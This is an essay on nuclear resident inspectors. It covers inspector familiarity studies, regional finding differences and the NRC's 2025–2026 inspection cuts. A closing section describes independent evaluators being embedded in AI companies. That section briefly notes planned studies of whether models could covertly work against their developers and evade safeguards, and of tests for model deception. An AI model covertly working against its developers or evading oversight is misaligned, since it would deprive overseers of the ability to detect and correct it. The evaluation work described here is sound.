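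The effect at Diablo Canyon was large. The staff said the physical walkdown of the feedwater systems took 13 percent of the inspectors' time on site in April. If that 13 percent was the five hours they spent near the equipment, the inspectors were at the plant for about 38 hours that month, roughly one person's working week for two reactors.

Inspectors working from home could read drawings, maintenance records and the company's database of defects, and interview engineers by telephone, but they could not see the condition of the pipes. The Diablo Canyon case also showed that inspectors and managers had never agreed on how much of a system someone had to see before calling the walkdown complete. The question had mattered less when residents were at the plant every day. The staff passed the case to the agency's wider review of lessons from the pandemic.

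Much of the change did not show up in the NRC's figures on inspection time, because the agency counts reading procedures, printing drawings and discussing a system with its engineers as direct inspection, wherever the inspector does them. In 2020 and 2021 inspectors nationwide still recorded about 90 percent of the hours budgeted for the procedure used at Diablo Canyon. When Volgenau's staff compared inspection plans in 1977, they counted only hours at the site.

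## Studies of whether inspectors who know a site find less

At Davis-Besse, the senior resident assumed that the company would deal properly with the boric acid because he had reviewed its corrosion program favorably the year before. A newcomer might have been more suspicious, or might have known too little to ask. We cannot tell from one case whether inspectors notice or report less as they get to know a site. Researchers have studied the question using large sets of inspection records from nuclear plants, factories and banks.

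### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Counting the violations an inspector records each year can't show on its own whether she misses more of them the longer she stays at a plant. Suppose she records ten in her first year and six in her fifth. At least three explanations fit: the plant had fewer violations, she noticed a smaller share of them, or she wrote up a smaller share of those she noticed.

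| | Violations at the plant | Share she records | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Fifth year, if the plant improved | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Fifth year, if she became less strict | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Fifth year, if the plant got worse and she became much less strict | 30 | 20% | 6 |

Her supervisor sees only the numbers ten and six. This matters because the NRC has cited falling numbers of findings when cutting inspection hours.

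An inspector can also see a violation and leave it out of her report. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. A low count of violations can therefore reflect pressure from an inspector's managers as well as her feelings about the company.

The national totals are just as hard to interpret. In 1987 GAO reported that the NRC had found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) reports that the agency recorded about 12,000 findings from 2000 through 2012, or about 920 a year. Plants had fewer sudden shutdowns by then, so some of the drop was probably real. But the NRC replaced its grading system in 2000, so the two totals count different things.

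A second inspector can help separate the explanations. Suppose two inspectors check the same plant independently. The first finds ten violations and the second finds eight, including four of the first inspector's ten. If the second inspector also caught 40 percent of all the violations at the plant, there are about 20, and the first inspector found half of them. This estimate is too low if some violations are so obvious that every inspector finds them.

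The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes a comparison by Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group. The group obtained confidential reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants, and compared them with the NRC's public reports. The NRC's reports included fewer than half of the shortcomings the industry's inspectors had identified. But NRC inspectors had access to the industry's findings, so they may have known about the other shortcomings and left them out, for example because those broke no NRC rule. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the NRC published than of what its inspectors noticed.

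### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to separate the condition of plants from how well inspectors found violations. He began with a Poisson model, a standard way to describe how often separate events occur at some average rate, and extended it to allow for inspectors missing violations and for violations lasting from one inspection to the next.

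In the simplest model of this type, the expected number of recorded violations is

d × λ

where λ is the average number of violations present and d is the share that the inspector detects. Records from one inspector at one plant can't separate the two. Records from several inspectors at several plants can, at least in part. In an invented example, inspector A records six violations at one plant and three at another, while inspector B records four and two. B records two-thirds as many as A at both plants, so he is probably less sharp or less strict, and both inspectors find half as many violations at the second plant. This gives only ratios, since A might be catching 90 percent of all violations or 30 percent. Violations that persist add some information, because if B finds in June a fault that was already there in March, A must have missed it.

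Feinstein used his models to study which factors were associated with violations, rank plants by their propensity to violate, and examine how detection rates varied among inspectors. He also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, meaning unusual events at a plant. The violations inspectors miss could all be trivial, but if the plants with the most undetected violations also have the most abnormal events, the missed violations matter for safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites his paper among several that document significant differences in how government inspectors apply the same rules.

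Rotation would be useful even if familiarity with a site never weakened inspectors' judgment, because some inspectors are lenient from the start. A lenient inspector does limited damage when several inspectors visit a plant in turn, but a lenient resident may stay for ten years. Rotation limits how long any plant has the same inspector.

The method is harder to apply to residents, because it needs inspectors who overlap at several plants and a resident spends nearly all her time at one. The overlap would have to come from changes of resident and from the week a year she spends at another site. Feinstein's stated aims also did not include measuring whether an inspector's detection rate changes the longer she stays, and his data predate the current grading system.

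### Four regional offices and one rulebook

In a 2013 report, GAO compared the findings of the NRC's four regions from 2000 through 2012. It separated low-level findings (Green findings and the least serious class of violation on the NRC's older enforcement scale) from more serious ones.

| | Region I (Northeast) | Region II (Southeast) | Region III (Midwest) | Region IV (West) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
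| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Average years in operation | 33.9 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
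| Reactors whose owner or manager runs several plants | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

Region IV had the fewest reactors and the most low-level findings. GAO stressed that Region IV made more than 3.5 times as many as Region II per inspection hour per reactor. This figure exaggerates the gap because it divides by both hours and reactors, and a region with more reactors has more inspection hours. Per inspection hour, Region IV made about 2.3 times as many.

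NRC officials offered several explanations, and GAO tested those for which it could get data:

- **More inspection hours produce more findings.** Region I spent the most hours per reactor but had fewer findings than Regions III and IV, so hours cannot explain the pattern.
- **Plants under closer watch attract more scrutiny.** Reactors in Region II spent about as much time under increased oversight as those in Region IV, roughly 11 of the 48 quarters from 2001 through 2012.
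- **Older reactors have more low-level problems.** Region IV's reactors were the youngest on average.
- **Companies with several plants apply the lessons of one to all.** This fits the two extremes, since Region II had the largest share of such reactors and Region IV the smallest. It does not fit the middle, where Region III had a larger share than Region I but more findings.

Officials also suggested that maintenance quality differed. Residents at one plant with many findings told GAO that its managers had put off repairs for years to save money. GAO could not test this explanation because the NRC had no readily available data.

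The remaining possibility was that the regions judged similar problems differently. Some NRC officials, including residents in Region IV, believed that their region pursued low-level findings more aggressively than the others. Branch chiefs disagreed about when a problem was more than minor, and a region could split one problem into several findings or combine several problems into one finding. An internal review in 2006 had similarly concluded that every region followed the guidance but each had its own culture.

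The serious findings support this explanation. Region IV had 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as Region II, but its rate of serious findings was only slightly higher. If its plants had been that much worse, they should have had many more serious findings too. Headquarters helps review serious findings, so regional habits have less influence on them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because serious findings made up only about 2 percent of the total and Region III had more of them than the other regions.

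GAO recommended that the NRC analyze the causes of the regional differences, and the agency agreed. CBS News reported that the NRC acknowledged the differences but defended the objectivity of its assessments. In 2009 the regions began lending one another inspectors for some team inspections. This kind of overlap can show whether differences come from stricter inspectors or worse plants, but NRC officials told GAO that the agency's sample was too small for agencywide conclusions.

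GAO did not test whether the time residents had spent at their plants affected their findings. All four regions had the same seven-year limit, however, so any effect of familiarity would have to be detected amid large differences between offices. A resident's findings may depend more on her branch chief than on her friendships at the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Terrible Thirteen* lists the sites with the highest weighted number of findings from 2022 to 2024. If the regions still differ as they did in GAO's data, a plant's place on that list also depends partly on which office inspects it.

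### Factory auditors who come back

The most direct test of how familiarity affects inspectors comes from audits of factories that make clothes, toys and electronics for international brands. Many brands hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers use child labor, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the largest such firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

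Their statistical model compares each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories don't affect the result. It also accounts for how many times the firm had audited the factory before, since a factory may fix the problems that earlier audits exposed. Audit teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had been to the factory before.

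The number of previous audits had a much larger effect. A factory's second audit found about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, the third about 2.2 fewer and the fourth about 2.8 fewer, whoever carried them out. If the same auditor did a factory's first and fourth audits, the fourth would find about three fewer violations, but only about a tenth of that drop would be linked to the auditor's return. The rest could be because factories improved or because they learned what to hide.

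Returning auditors might record fewer violations because they look where they found problems last time, or because they have grown friendly with the managers. The study could not determine which. It also doesn't rule out a more innocent explanation, that an auditor who knows a factory may recognize that an apparent violation is not one.

The estimate would be misleading if the firm tended to send returning auditors to factories that were already improving. Managers said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes this less likely. The researchers also checked how the firm assigned its more experienced and better-trained auditors and found no sign of this bias.

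Other characteristics of the team mattered about as much as familiarity or more:

- Teams with longer service at the auditing firm recorded more violations, though the gain shrank with each year and, on the study's estimates, stopped after roughly nine.
- Each additional training course that the best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations.
- Teams recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did.

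For resident inspectors, the first and second results suggest the opposite of the finding on familiarity. They gain general experience and knowledge of one plant at the same time, so the two effects could partly cancel out. The result on payment applies less to the NRC because, although it bills companies for its inspectors' time, a company cannot hire a different regulator.

The study is little help in deciding how long a tour should be. It compares teams with a returning auditor to teams without one, so it cannot show whether judgment declines after two years or after eight. A factory auditor also visits from time to time, whereas a resident sees the same people every day. Daily contact could create stronger friendships than the auditors formed, but it also gives the resident far more chances to notice things.

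### Bank examiners who take turns

In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns overseeing some state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance. Researchers can therefore compare two supervisors of the same bank without worrying that one of them chose the easier banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. They also reported that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors.

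A later account, *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, attributes the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for the idea that supervisors were hoping for jobs in the industry. Concern for the local economy could also influence residents, since they live near the plant and their neighbors may work there. But these banks alternated between separate agencies with their own staff and budgets, while a new NRC resident works for the same regional office as the old one. Changing residents therefore brings less independence than changing agencies. A visit by a team from another region is the closer parallel at a nuclear plant.

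In 1983 GAO urged the NRC to drop compulsory moves for residents, but in 2024 it recommended that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, consider rotating some of its case managers, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO based this on examiners' accounts of biased behavior, including managers who overrode examiners' assessments without adequate support. These accounts are a reason for concern, but they do not measure what rotation would achieve.

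Research on banks also supports being on site. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations from 2005 to 2023. They used a model to predict each bank's rating from its previous ratings and observable data, then measured how far examiners' ratings departed from the predictions. Examiners who worked on site departed further than those who worked remotely, by about 12 percent of the average departure. Examiners whose office was at least 50 miles from the bank stayed closer to the predictions than those based nearer, by about 15 percent of the average departure. The effect of working on site was concentrated among banks without traded shares, about which outsiders know least.

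A departure from a model could be a mistake or an insight. The researchers found that when an examiner rated a bank more leniently than expected, its share of bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the average share was 1.3 percent. Some examiners were also persistently tougher than others, which is consistent with Feinstein's work on nuclear inspectors. Nuclear plants resemble the banks without traded shares, because outsiders can see little of their condition. The study supports having inspectors on site but does not measure the effect of keeping the same person there for years.

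Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* describes a study that found a lack of supervision led to about 24 additional bank failures.

### What a study of residents would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of resident inspectors on nuclear safety, or the effect of a resident's years at one plant. Such a study would need a measure of safety that does not depend on the inspector. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) uses one, the safety events that each plant had to report. It finds that a 1 percent longer review of a reactor's operating license went with about 0.4 percent fewer such events a month once the reactor was running. This result concerns the NRC's scrutiny before a plant opened. It held with many controls, but the plants with the longest reviews may still have differed in other ways.

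The NRC has the data for a similar study of residents. Every December it records how long each resident has been on site, and it also keeps records of findings and reported events. Researchers could compare the same plant before and after a change of resident. The most useful cases would be residents who left because they had reached the tour limit, since the timing didn't depend on the plant's performance. If findings jumped when a new resident arrived while reported events stayed level, the old resident had probably been recording less.

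Such a study could detect a large effect but probably not a small one. GAO's figures work out to about eight low-level findings per reactor per year, and chance would often move that number by two or three. If familiar residents recorded 4 percent fewer findings, as the factory auditors did, the difference would be one finding every three years at each reactor. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,200 reactor-years with familiar residents and the same number with new ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With about 100 reactors, that would take 24 years. Detecting a drop of a quarter would take only about 30 reactor-years on each side, so the NRC could check fairly quickly whether long tours cause a serious loss of vigilance.

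## The 2025 and 2026 cuts to reactor inspection

In March 2026 the NRC's Commissioners approved the largest change to routine plant inspection since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000. A typical site with two reactors used to receive about 2,000 hours of baseline inspection a year and will now receive about 1,250 or somewhat fewer. Every existing plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, but their work changes. The NRC had no study showing how far it could cut inspection before safety suffered. Its staff relied mainly on evidence that plants get into trouble much less often than they did 25 years ago.

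### Orders from Congress and the President

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 was meant to speed the arrival of new reactors. Section 507 required the NRC to report on specific ways to make inspection more efficient, including procedures that concentrate on the greatest risks, more use of information technology, and staff training. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued on May 23, 2025, also called for a lighter burden on companies. Section 5(g) directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

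Thirteen days later the staff sent the Commissioners SECY-25-0045, the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). One change it described needed no vote. Since July 1, 2025, inspectors have completed the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of aiming for an average number between the minimum and the maximum. One maintenance procedure allows 12 to 22 samples, so inspectors now complete 12 instead of about 17.

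The staff also asked the Commissioners to change how findings affect a plant's place in the Action Matrix, and the Commissioners agreed in January 2026:

- A White finding no longer moves a plant to a worse column if the company identified the problem itself, though the NRC still inspects the repair.
- White findings no longer add up. Three in one area used to put a plant in the third column, which now takes a Yellow.

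The staff wanted to reward companies for looking for problems at their own plants, and estimated that companies had identified about 20 percent of the White findings of the previous ten years. They also pointed out that no plant had reached the third column through accumulated White findings since 2015. The old rule may still have encouraged some companies to act before they received a third White finding.

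The Commissioners also decided that future changes to the ROP will no longer need their approval unless a majority considers a particular change a matter of policy. This may matter more in the long run. Staff will normally just inform them of changes, sometimes in notes that the NRC does not always release, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Staff can use this power to restore inspections as well as cut them, but the public may learn of either only afterwards.

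### From 2,012 hours to about 1,250

The NRC staff had planned to develop better performance indicators, then cut inspection where the indicators gave a good enough view of a plant. They dropped this plan after industry representatives told them that the agency already had access to the data it needed. SECY-26-0014, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), recommended cutting inspection without first developing better indicators.

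The NRC staff estimated that the baseline program at a site with two pressurized water reactors took about 2,165 hours a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the changes. A 38 percent cut leaves roughly 1,250. The staff's breakdown starts from a slightly different total, and the percentages below are calculated from the hours.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
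| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48 |
| Problem resolution, event follow-up and indicator checks | 327 | 165 | 50 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38 |

The staff proposed to drop five of the residents' procedures, on flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and checking performance indicators, and to move the parts they considered most important into other procedures. They reduced fire protection samples from 16–24 a year to 12–20, although they described fire as a significant contributor to the risk of core damage. Citing inspector surveys and the industry's performance, they also cut the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor head at Davis-Besse. Residents' instructions to pursue small unexplained leaks partly make up for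 this cut.

Bradley Crowell, one of the five Commissioners, objected to the staff's choice of starting point. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he points out that baseline hours rose after 2000 and peaked near 2,400 from 2007 to 2012. Measured from that peak, the cut is almost half. The staff had argued that plants improved much faster than inspection shrank. If hours had stayed level for 25 years, the NRC would have been slow to respond to better performance, but it had already cut them by about 16 percent from the peak.

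### The vote of March 2026

All five Commissioners approved the proposal but changed two parts of it. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection that visits each plant every two years to judge how well the company finds and fixes its own problems. Over ten years, the procedure that includes this visit had produced 972 findings, more than any other. Twelve were White, but residents and regional inspectors had found all of those in their ordinary work, not during the team inspection.

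The Commissioners kept the team. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that leaving the job to residents would lose a "fresh perspective" on the company's program. Crowell thought the staff had applied the wrong test, because the team is meant to judge whether the company's system works, not to catch individual serious lapses. Both are good arguments for a plant like Davis-Besse, where an outsider might have asked why nothing had come of the residents' evidence, though the 2001 team did not. The new team will have two members instead of four and will come every three years.

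The Commissioners cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. Under the old program, each plant received one 490-hour engineering inspection and three 210-hour ones every four years, an average of 280 hours a year. The staff proposed one 175-hour inspection each year. At the urging of the chairman, Ho Nieh, the Commission decided to hold it every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year, or 79 percent less than under the old program.

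Crowell and Matthew Marzano had both wanted an engineering inspection every year. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, explains that a low number of serious findings is a poor measure of these inspections, because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing and most of what they find has not yet done any harm. Nieh answered that inspectors can sample engineering work through other procedures when they need to.

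The published figure of 38 percent probably understates the cut because it is based on a yearly engineering inspection. Holding that inspection every three years removes about 117 more hours a year. The remaining problem-resolution team would restore some of that time. Two people working for two weeks, for example, would add an average of about 53 hours a year. On those assumptions, a site would receive around 1,180 hours a year, a cut of about 41 percent.

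The Commission's decision memorandum of March 25, 2026 attached several conditions:

- Residents must receive training in the specialist work they take over.
- Regional inspectors must receive refresher training, and the staff must prepare them to work on licensing too, as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".
- The staff must review the new engineering inspections after 24 months.
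- The staff must also assess the combined effect of the inspection cuts and the other regulatory changes within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order.

The memorandum also allows the staff to adjust the program again if safety performance declines significantly. Crowell had wanted the staff to state by the end of 2026 which indicators they would watch and what results would mean that the cuts had done harm. The memorandum does not require this, so the staff may have to decide what counts as a significant decline after seeing the numbers.

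### Different work for residents

The cuts would change the duties of on-site inspectors but not their number, although NRC officials told CNN reporter Nilsen that these inspectors would not be affected. The staff's plan removes a net 232 hours a year from residents' work under the baseline program at a typical site. To fill the time, residents would spend 40 to 80 hours helping with the engineering inspection and about 60 on emergency preparedness, security, operator requalification and spent fuel storage, all of which had mainly been the job of region-based inspectors.

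This would have left 92 to 132 hours. With an engineering inspection only every third year, about 150 hours remain, or an hour and a half a week for each of two residents. The staff call these hours "surge capacity", which residents would use to follow up events, cover for vacancies and occasionally take extra samples at a plant that is doing badly.

Marzano worried about the added burden and whether residents would still have enough specialists to call on. The training condition partly addresses these concerns. It is also overdue, since unqualified residents had been inspecting spent fuel storage in Region II.

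The cuts reduce visits from the regional offices much more than the residents' own inspections. If residents account for 232 of the 773 hours that the staff proposed to cut, region-based inspectors account for about 540, or 70 percent. In 1977 Volgenau's staff had listed regular visits by regional inspectors as one safeguard against a resident losing objectivity. The NRC is reducing those visits just after extending the maximum tour from seven years to ten. A resident who joins an inspection team at her own plant also takes an outsider's place. She may know more about the plant, which the staff counted as an advantage, but she cannot bring a fresh view of a place she sees every day.

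### Catching a problem early may no longer count

The Commissioners also raised the threshold for a finding. Under the new criteria, a lapse is more than minor only if it had some actual impact, such as a reactor shutdown, equipment that could not do its job, or an uncontrolled exposure to radiation. If a lapse reduced a safety margin but the equipment would still work, the inspector will normally treat it as minor. The company must still correct a minor lapse, but it will not usually appear as a finding in a public report.

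In the invented feedwater pump case, the engineer's closing of the vibration report would still be a finding because the pump later failed its test. If the resident had noticed the closed report in the second month, while the pump still worked, the same lapse would now be minor, so catching it earlier would make it less likely to go on record.

One of the staff's reasons for the change was that inspectors and regions had long disagreed about which issues were more than minor. Special training in 2015 had helped only for a time. The staff also found that other federal regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, concentrate formal enforcement on serious, willful or repeated violations. A test of actual impact should be easier to apply consistently than one based on what might have happened.

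The official who signed for Region III, the NRC office that supervised Davis-Besse, did not concur with the paper, according to its sign-off sheet. The NRC has not published the objection, which concerned the new threshold, but Crowell describes a differing view from the staff that is probably the same one. In that view, raising the threshold and abolishing the problem-resolution team together would leave a gap in which the NRC might not notice small problems before they grew. The Commissioners kept the team, which addressed half of this objection. Marzano also wanted public reports to include the company's tracking information for lapses that inspectors identified, so that later inspectors could check the repairs.

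The number of Green findings will now fall regardless of what happens at the plants. Finding counts were already ambiguous, and the NRC won't be able to compare counts from before and after the change.

### The case that plants are safer

For this reason the staff gave less weight to Green findings and relied on four other measures.

| Measure | Change | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors (events or equipment failures that could have led toward core damage) | Down about 60% from 2000 to 2024 | The number varies from year to year and does not measure any one plant |
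| Scrams | Average since 2020 about half that of the first five years | A slight rise in the latest years |
| Findings worse than Green | Average since 2015 about 70% lower than in 2000–2014 | The NRC changed some security thresholds |
| Performance indicators worse than Green | Average since 2015 about 86% lower than in 2000–2014 | Companies report the data |

Precursors and scrams are the best evidence because neither depends much on how strict an inspector is. Plant closures explain little of the decline, since the staff found essentially the same decline per operating reactor. The staff credited much of the fall in serious findings to plant changes, such as added backup equipment, that make any single failure less dangerous. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* draws the same conclusion from these trends and adds that plants made such improvements after Fukushima.

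This is good evidence that an hour of inspection now prevents less harm on average than it did in 2000, because there is less harm to prevent, but it doesn't show that 1,250 hours are enough. The plants improved while receiving about 2,000 hours or more, and inspection may have helped produce that improvement, a caveat that also applies to Travers's case for dropping the extra resident. The staff acknowledged that they could not derive the right number of hours from the trends.

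The modest cut since 2012 is somewhat more informative. Inspection hours fell about 16 percent from their peak, yet scrams since 2020 have been far below their early rate. If every hour had been essential, that cut should have done some visible harm. But the new cut is more than twice as large, and scrams rose a little in the most recent years.

The fleet average can also improve, with fewer precursors each year, while one plant has serious problems that its good record doesn't show, as happened at Davis-Besse.

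The staff's own figures give reason to doubt that they made the cuts in the right places. SECY-25-0045 reviewed the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent came from equipment or other failures, inspections of events, company event reports or residents' follow-up of selected problems. The other 35 percent, about 29 findings, came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Those three areas used 27 percent of baseline hours before the changes, so they produced more than their share of serious findings. Yet the NRC cut inspection in these areas by 48 percent and everything else by 35 percent. Jeremy Groom, then acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the cuts in a video to staff by saying that programs in these areas "don't yield a lot of findings". That may be true of findings in general, but not of serious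 ones. A better defense would be that serious findings in these areas seldom involve a risk of core damage.

The NRC's promise to reverse course if safety declines depends on noticing the decline. Suppose the fleet now has ten accident precursors a year and the cuts raise that rate by a third. Over two years there would be about 27 precursors on average, instead of 20. The count would have to reach about 28 before chance was an unlikely explanation, so the agency would have less than an even chance of detecting the change. Slow damage such as corrosion might not appear in the figures by December 2028, when the staff aim to finish their first full assessment.

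### Company-run attack drills

The Commissioners approved the companion paper on security, SECY-26-0015, in early April 2026. It replaces eight of the 11 security inspection procedures with two, which focus on watching guards perform instead of checking requirements one by one. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) lists the eight, which include access control, security training and fitness for duty.

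The most important change is to "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team tests a plant's guards. Federal law requires one at least every three years. The NRC has run its own exercises using laser equipment, but after the current three-year cycle it will observe a single exercise that the company runs. Until then, companies may write the scenario, using targets and lines of attack that the NRC selects. Safford told the staff to present a plan for the transition by June 2028.

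The staff also wanted to stop labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective", because they thought this made companies treat a drill as something to win. Companies may well learn more from a drill when they have less to lose by doing badly. But a company that designs its own test has some reason to make it one it can pass, so the NRC will have to judge how hard the test is as well as how well the guards perform. The agency relied on the company to investigate its own guards at Peach Bottom in 2007, and the company found nothing.

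### Independence and the loss of staff

Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She compared the changes with Japan before the Fukushima accident, where close ties between the government and the plant's owner had allowed the owner to inspect itself. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blamed the executive orders. A White House office can now review the NRC's reactor safety rules before they take effect. NRC spokesperson Scott Burnell did not comment on the criticism.

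American plants still have two federal inspectors on site with free access, so the comparison with Japan goes too far as a description of the inspection program. The Commissioners did not simply obey the White House either, since they rejected part of the staff's proposal as too weak. But the staff began with an order to reduce burdens and then looked for evidence that reductions were safe. They openly listed drawbacks, including the risk that inspectors would miss some hidden design faults and take longer to see early signs of declining performance.

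Burnell defended the cuts by saying that performance had steadily improved while inspections averaged more than 1,900 hours a year, and that the NRC could adjust the hours later. The improvement he cited happened under the program the agency is replacing. Stephen Burns, another former chair, did not think a reduction was wrong in itself, but he wanted the NRC to evaluate whether it had made the right one. An unnamed NRC employee who criticized the cuts did not expect them to lead to another major accident, but thought that inspectors would overlook things and that more of them would leave.

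GAO reported in September 2026 that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers over hiring and pay, but by July 2026 it had used only one, to award $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that many of those who left were senior experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. These totals do not show how many of the departing employees were inspectors.

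A shortage of inspectors is a reasonable argument for doing fewer inspections well, but the Commission wants to use some of the freed time for licensing. Crowell compared this with the preoccupation with licensing that investigators had criticized after Three Mile Island. He also doubted that inspectors and license reviewers could easily do each other's jobs after short courses. The White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would remove another 196 positions and cut funds by 24.2 percent for the Inspector General's office, which wrote the critical inquiries into Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse and Diablo Canyon.

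### New reactors may have no residents

The promise of two residents applies only to the current fleet of large reactors cooled by ordinary water. The NRC is developing a separate oversight program for advanced reactors, and its staff wrote that it will determine "if resident inspectors are needed" at them.

There is a sensible case for not stationing residents at the smallest reactors. A few hours after shutdown, a reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat gives off only about 100 kilowatts, compared with 30 megawatts for a large one, and two full-time inspectors could cost more than the risk justifies. In 1980 the NRC assigned only one resident to some of its smallest plants. But the staff's argument for less inspection rests on 25 years of good performance by existing reactors, and new designs have no such record. Inspectors would also have the most to learn in a new design's early years.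 The NRC could start with residents and withdraw them once a design has a good operating record.

In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight for both existing and new plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes the aims as removing outdated requirements and allowing more flexibility. The number of residents does not depend on this rule, because the NRC sets staffing by policy, but their access to plants might. The Commission expects the rules under the executive order to affect Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which includes the section that gives residents their offices and their right to enter the plant unannounced.

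## Proposals to place inspectors inside AI companies

In September 2026, six months after the NRC's Commissioners approved the cuts to reactor inspection, Dario Amodei asked the leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them for long periods. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The evaluators would have about the same access as a company's own risk staff and could publish their findings with limited redactions. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by CNBC. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company as well.

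These embedded evaluators work inside a company at its invitation, so the company can negotiate what they see, whom they talk to and what they publish. A federal regulation, by contrast, requires nuclear plant licensees to admit resident inspectors.

### The first placements

As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

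Anthropic announced the first placement on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The evaluators come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticize those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

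Anthropic gives other evaluators a more limited role. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. In September, Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator but was still working out the terms.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

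| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
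| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; public results only on released models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI offers these groups material that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But it limits Apollo to agreed questions, models and periods, and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach its team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether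 to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

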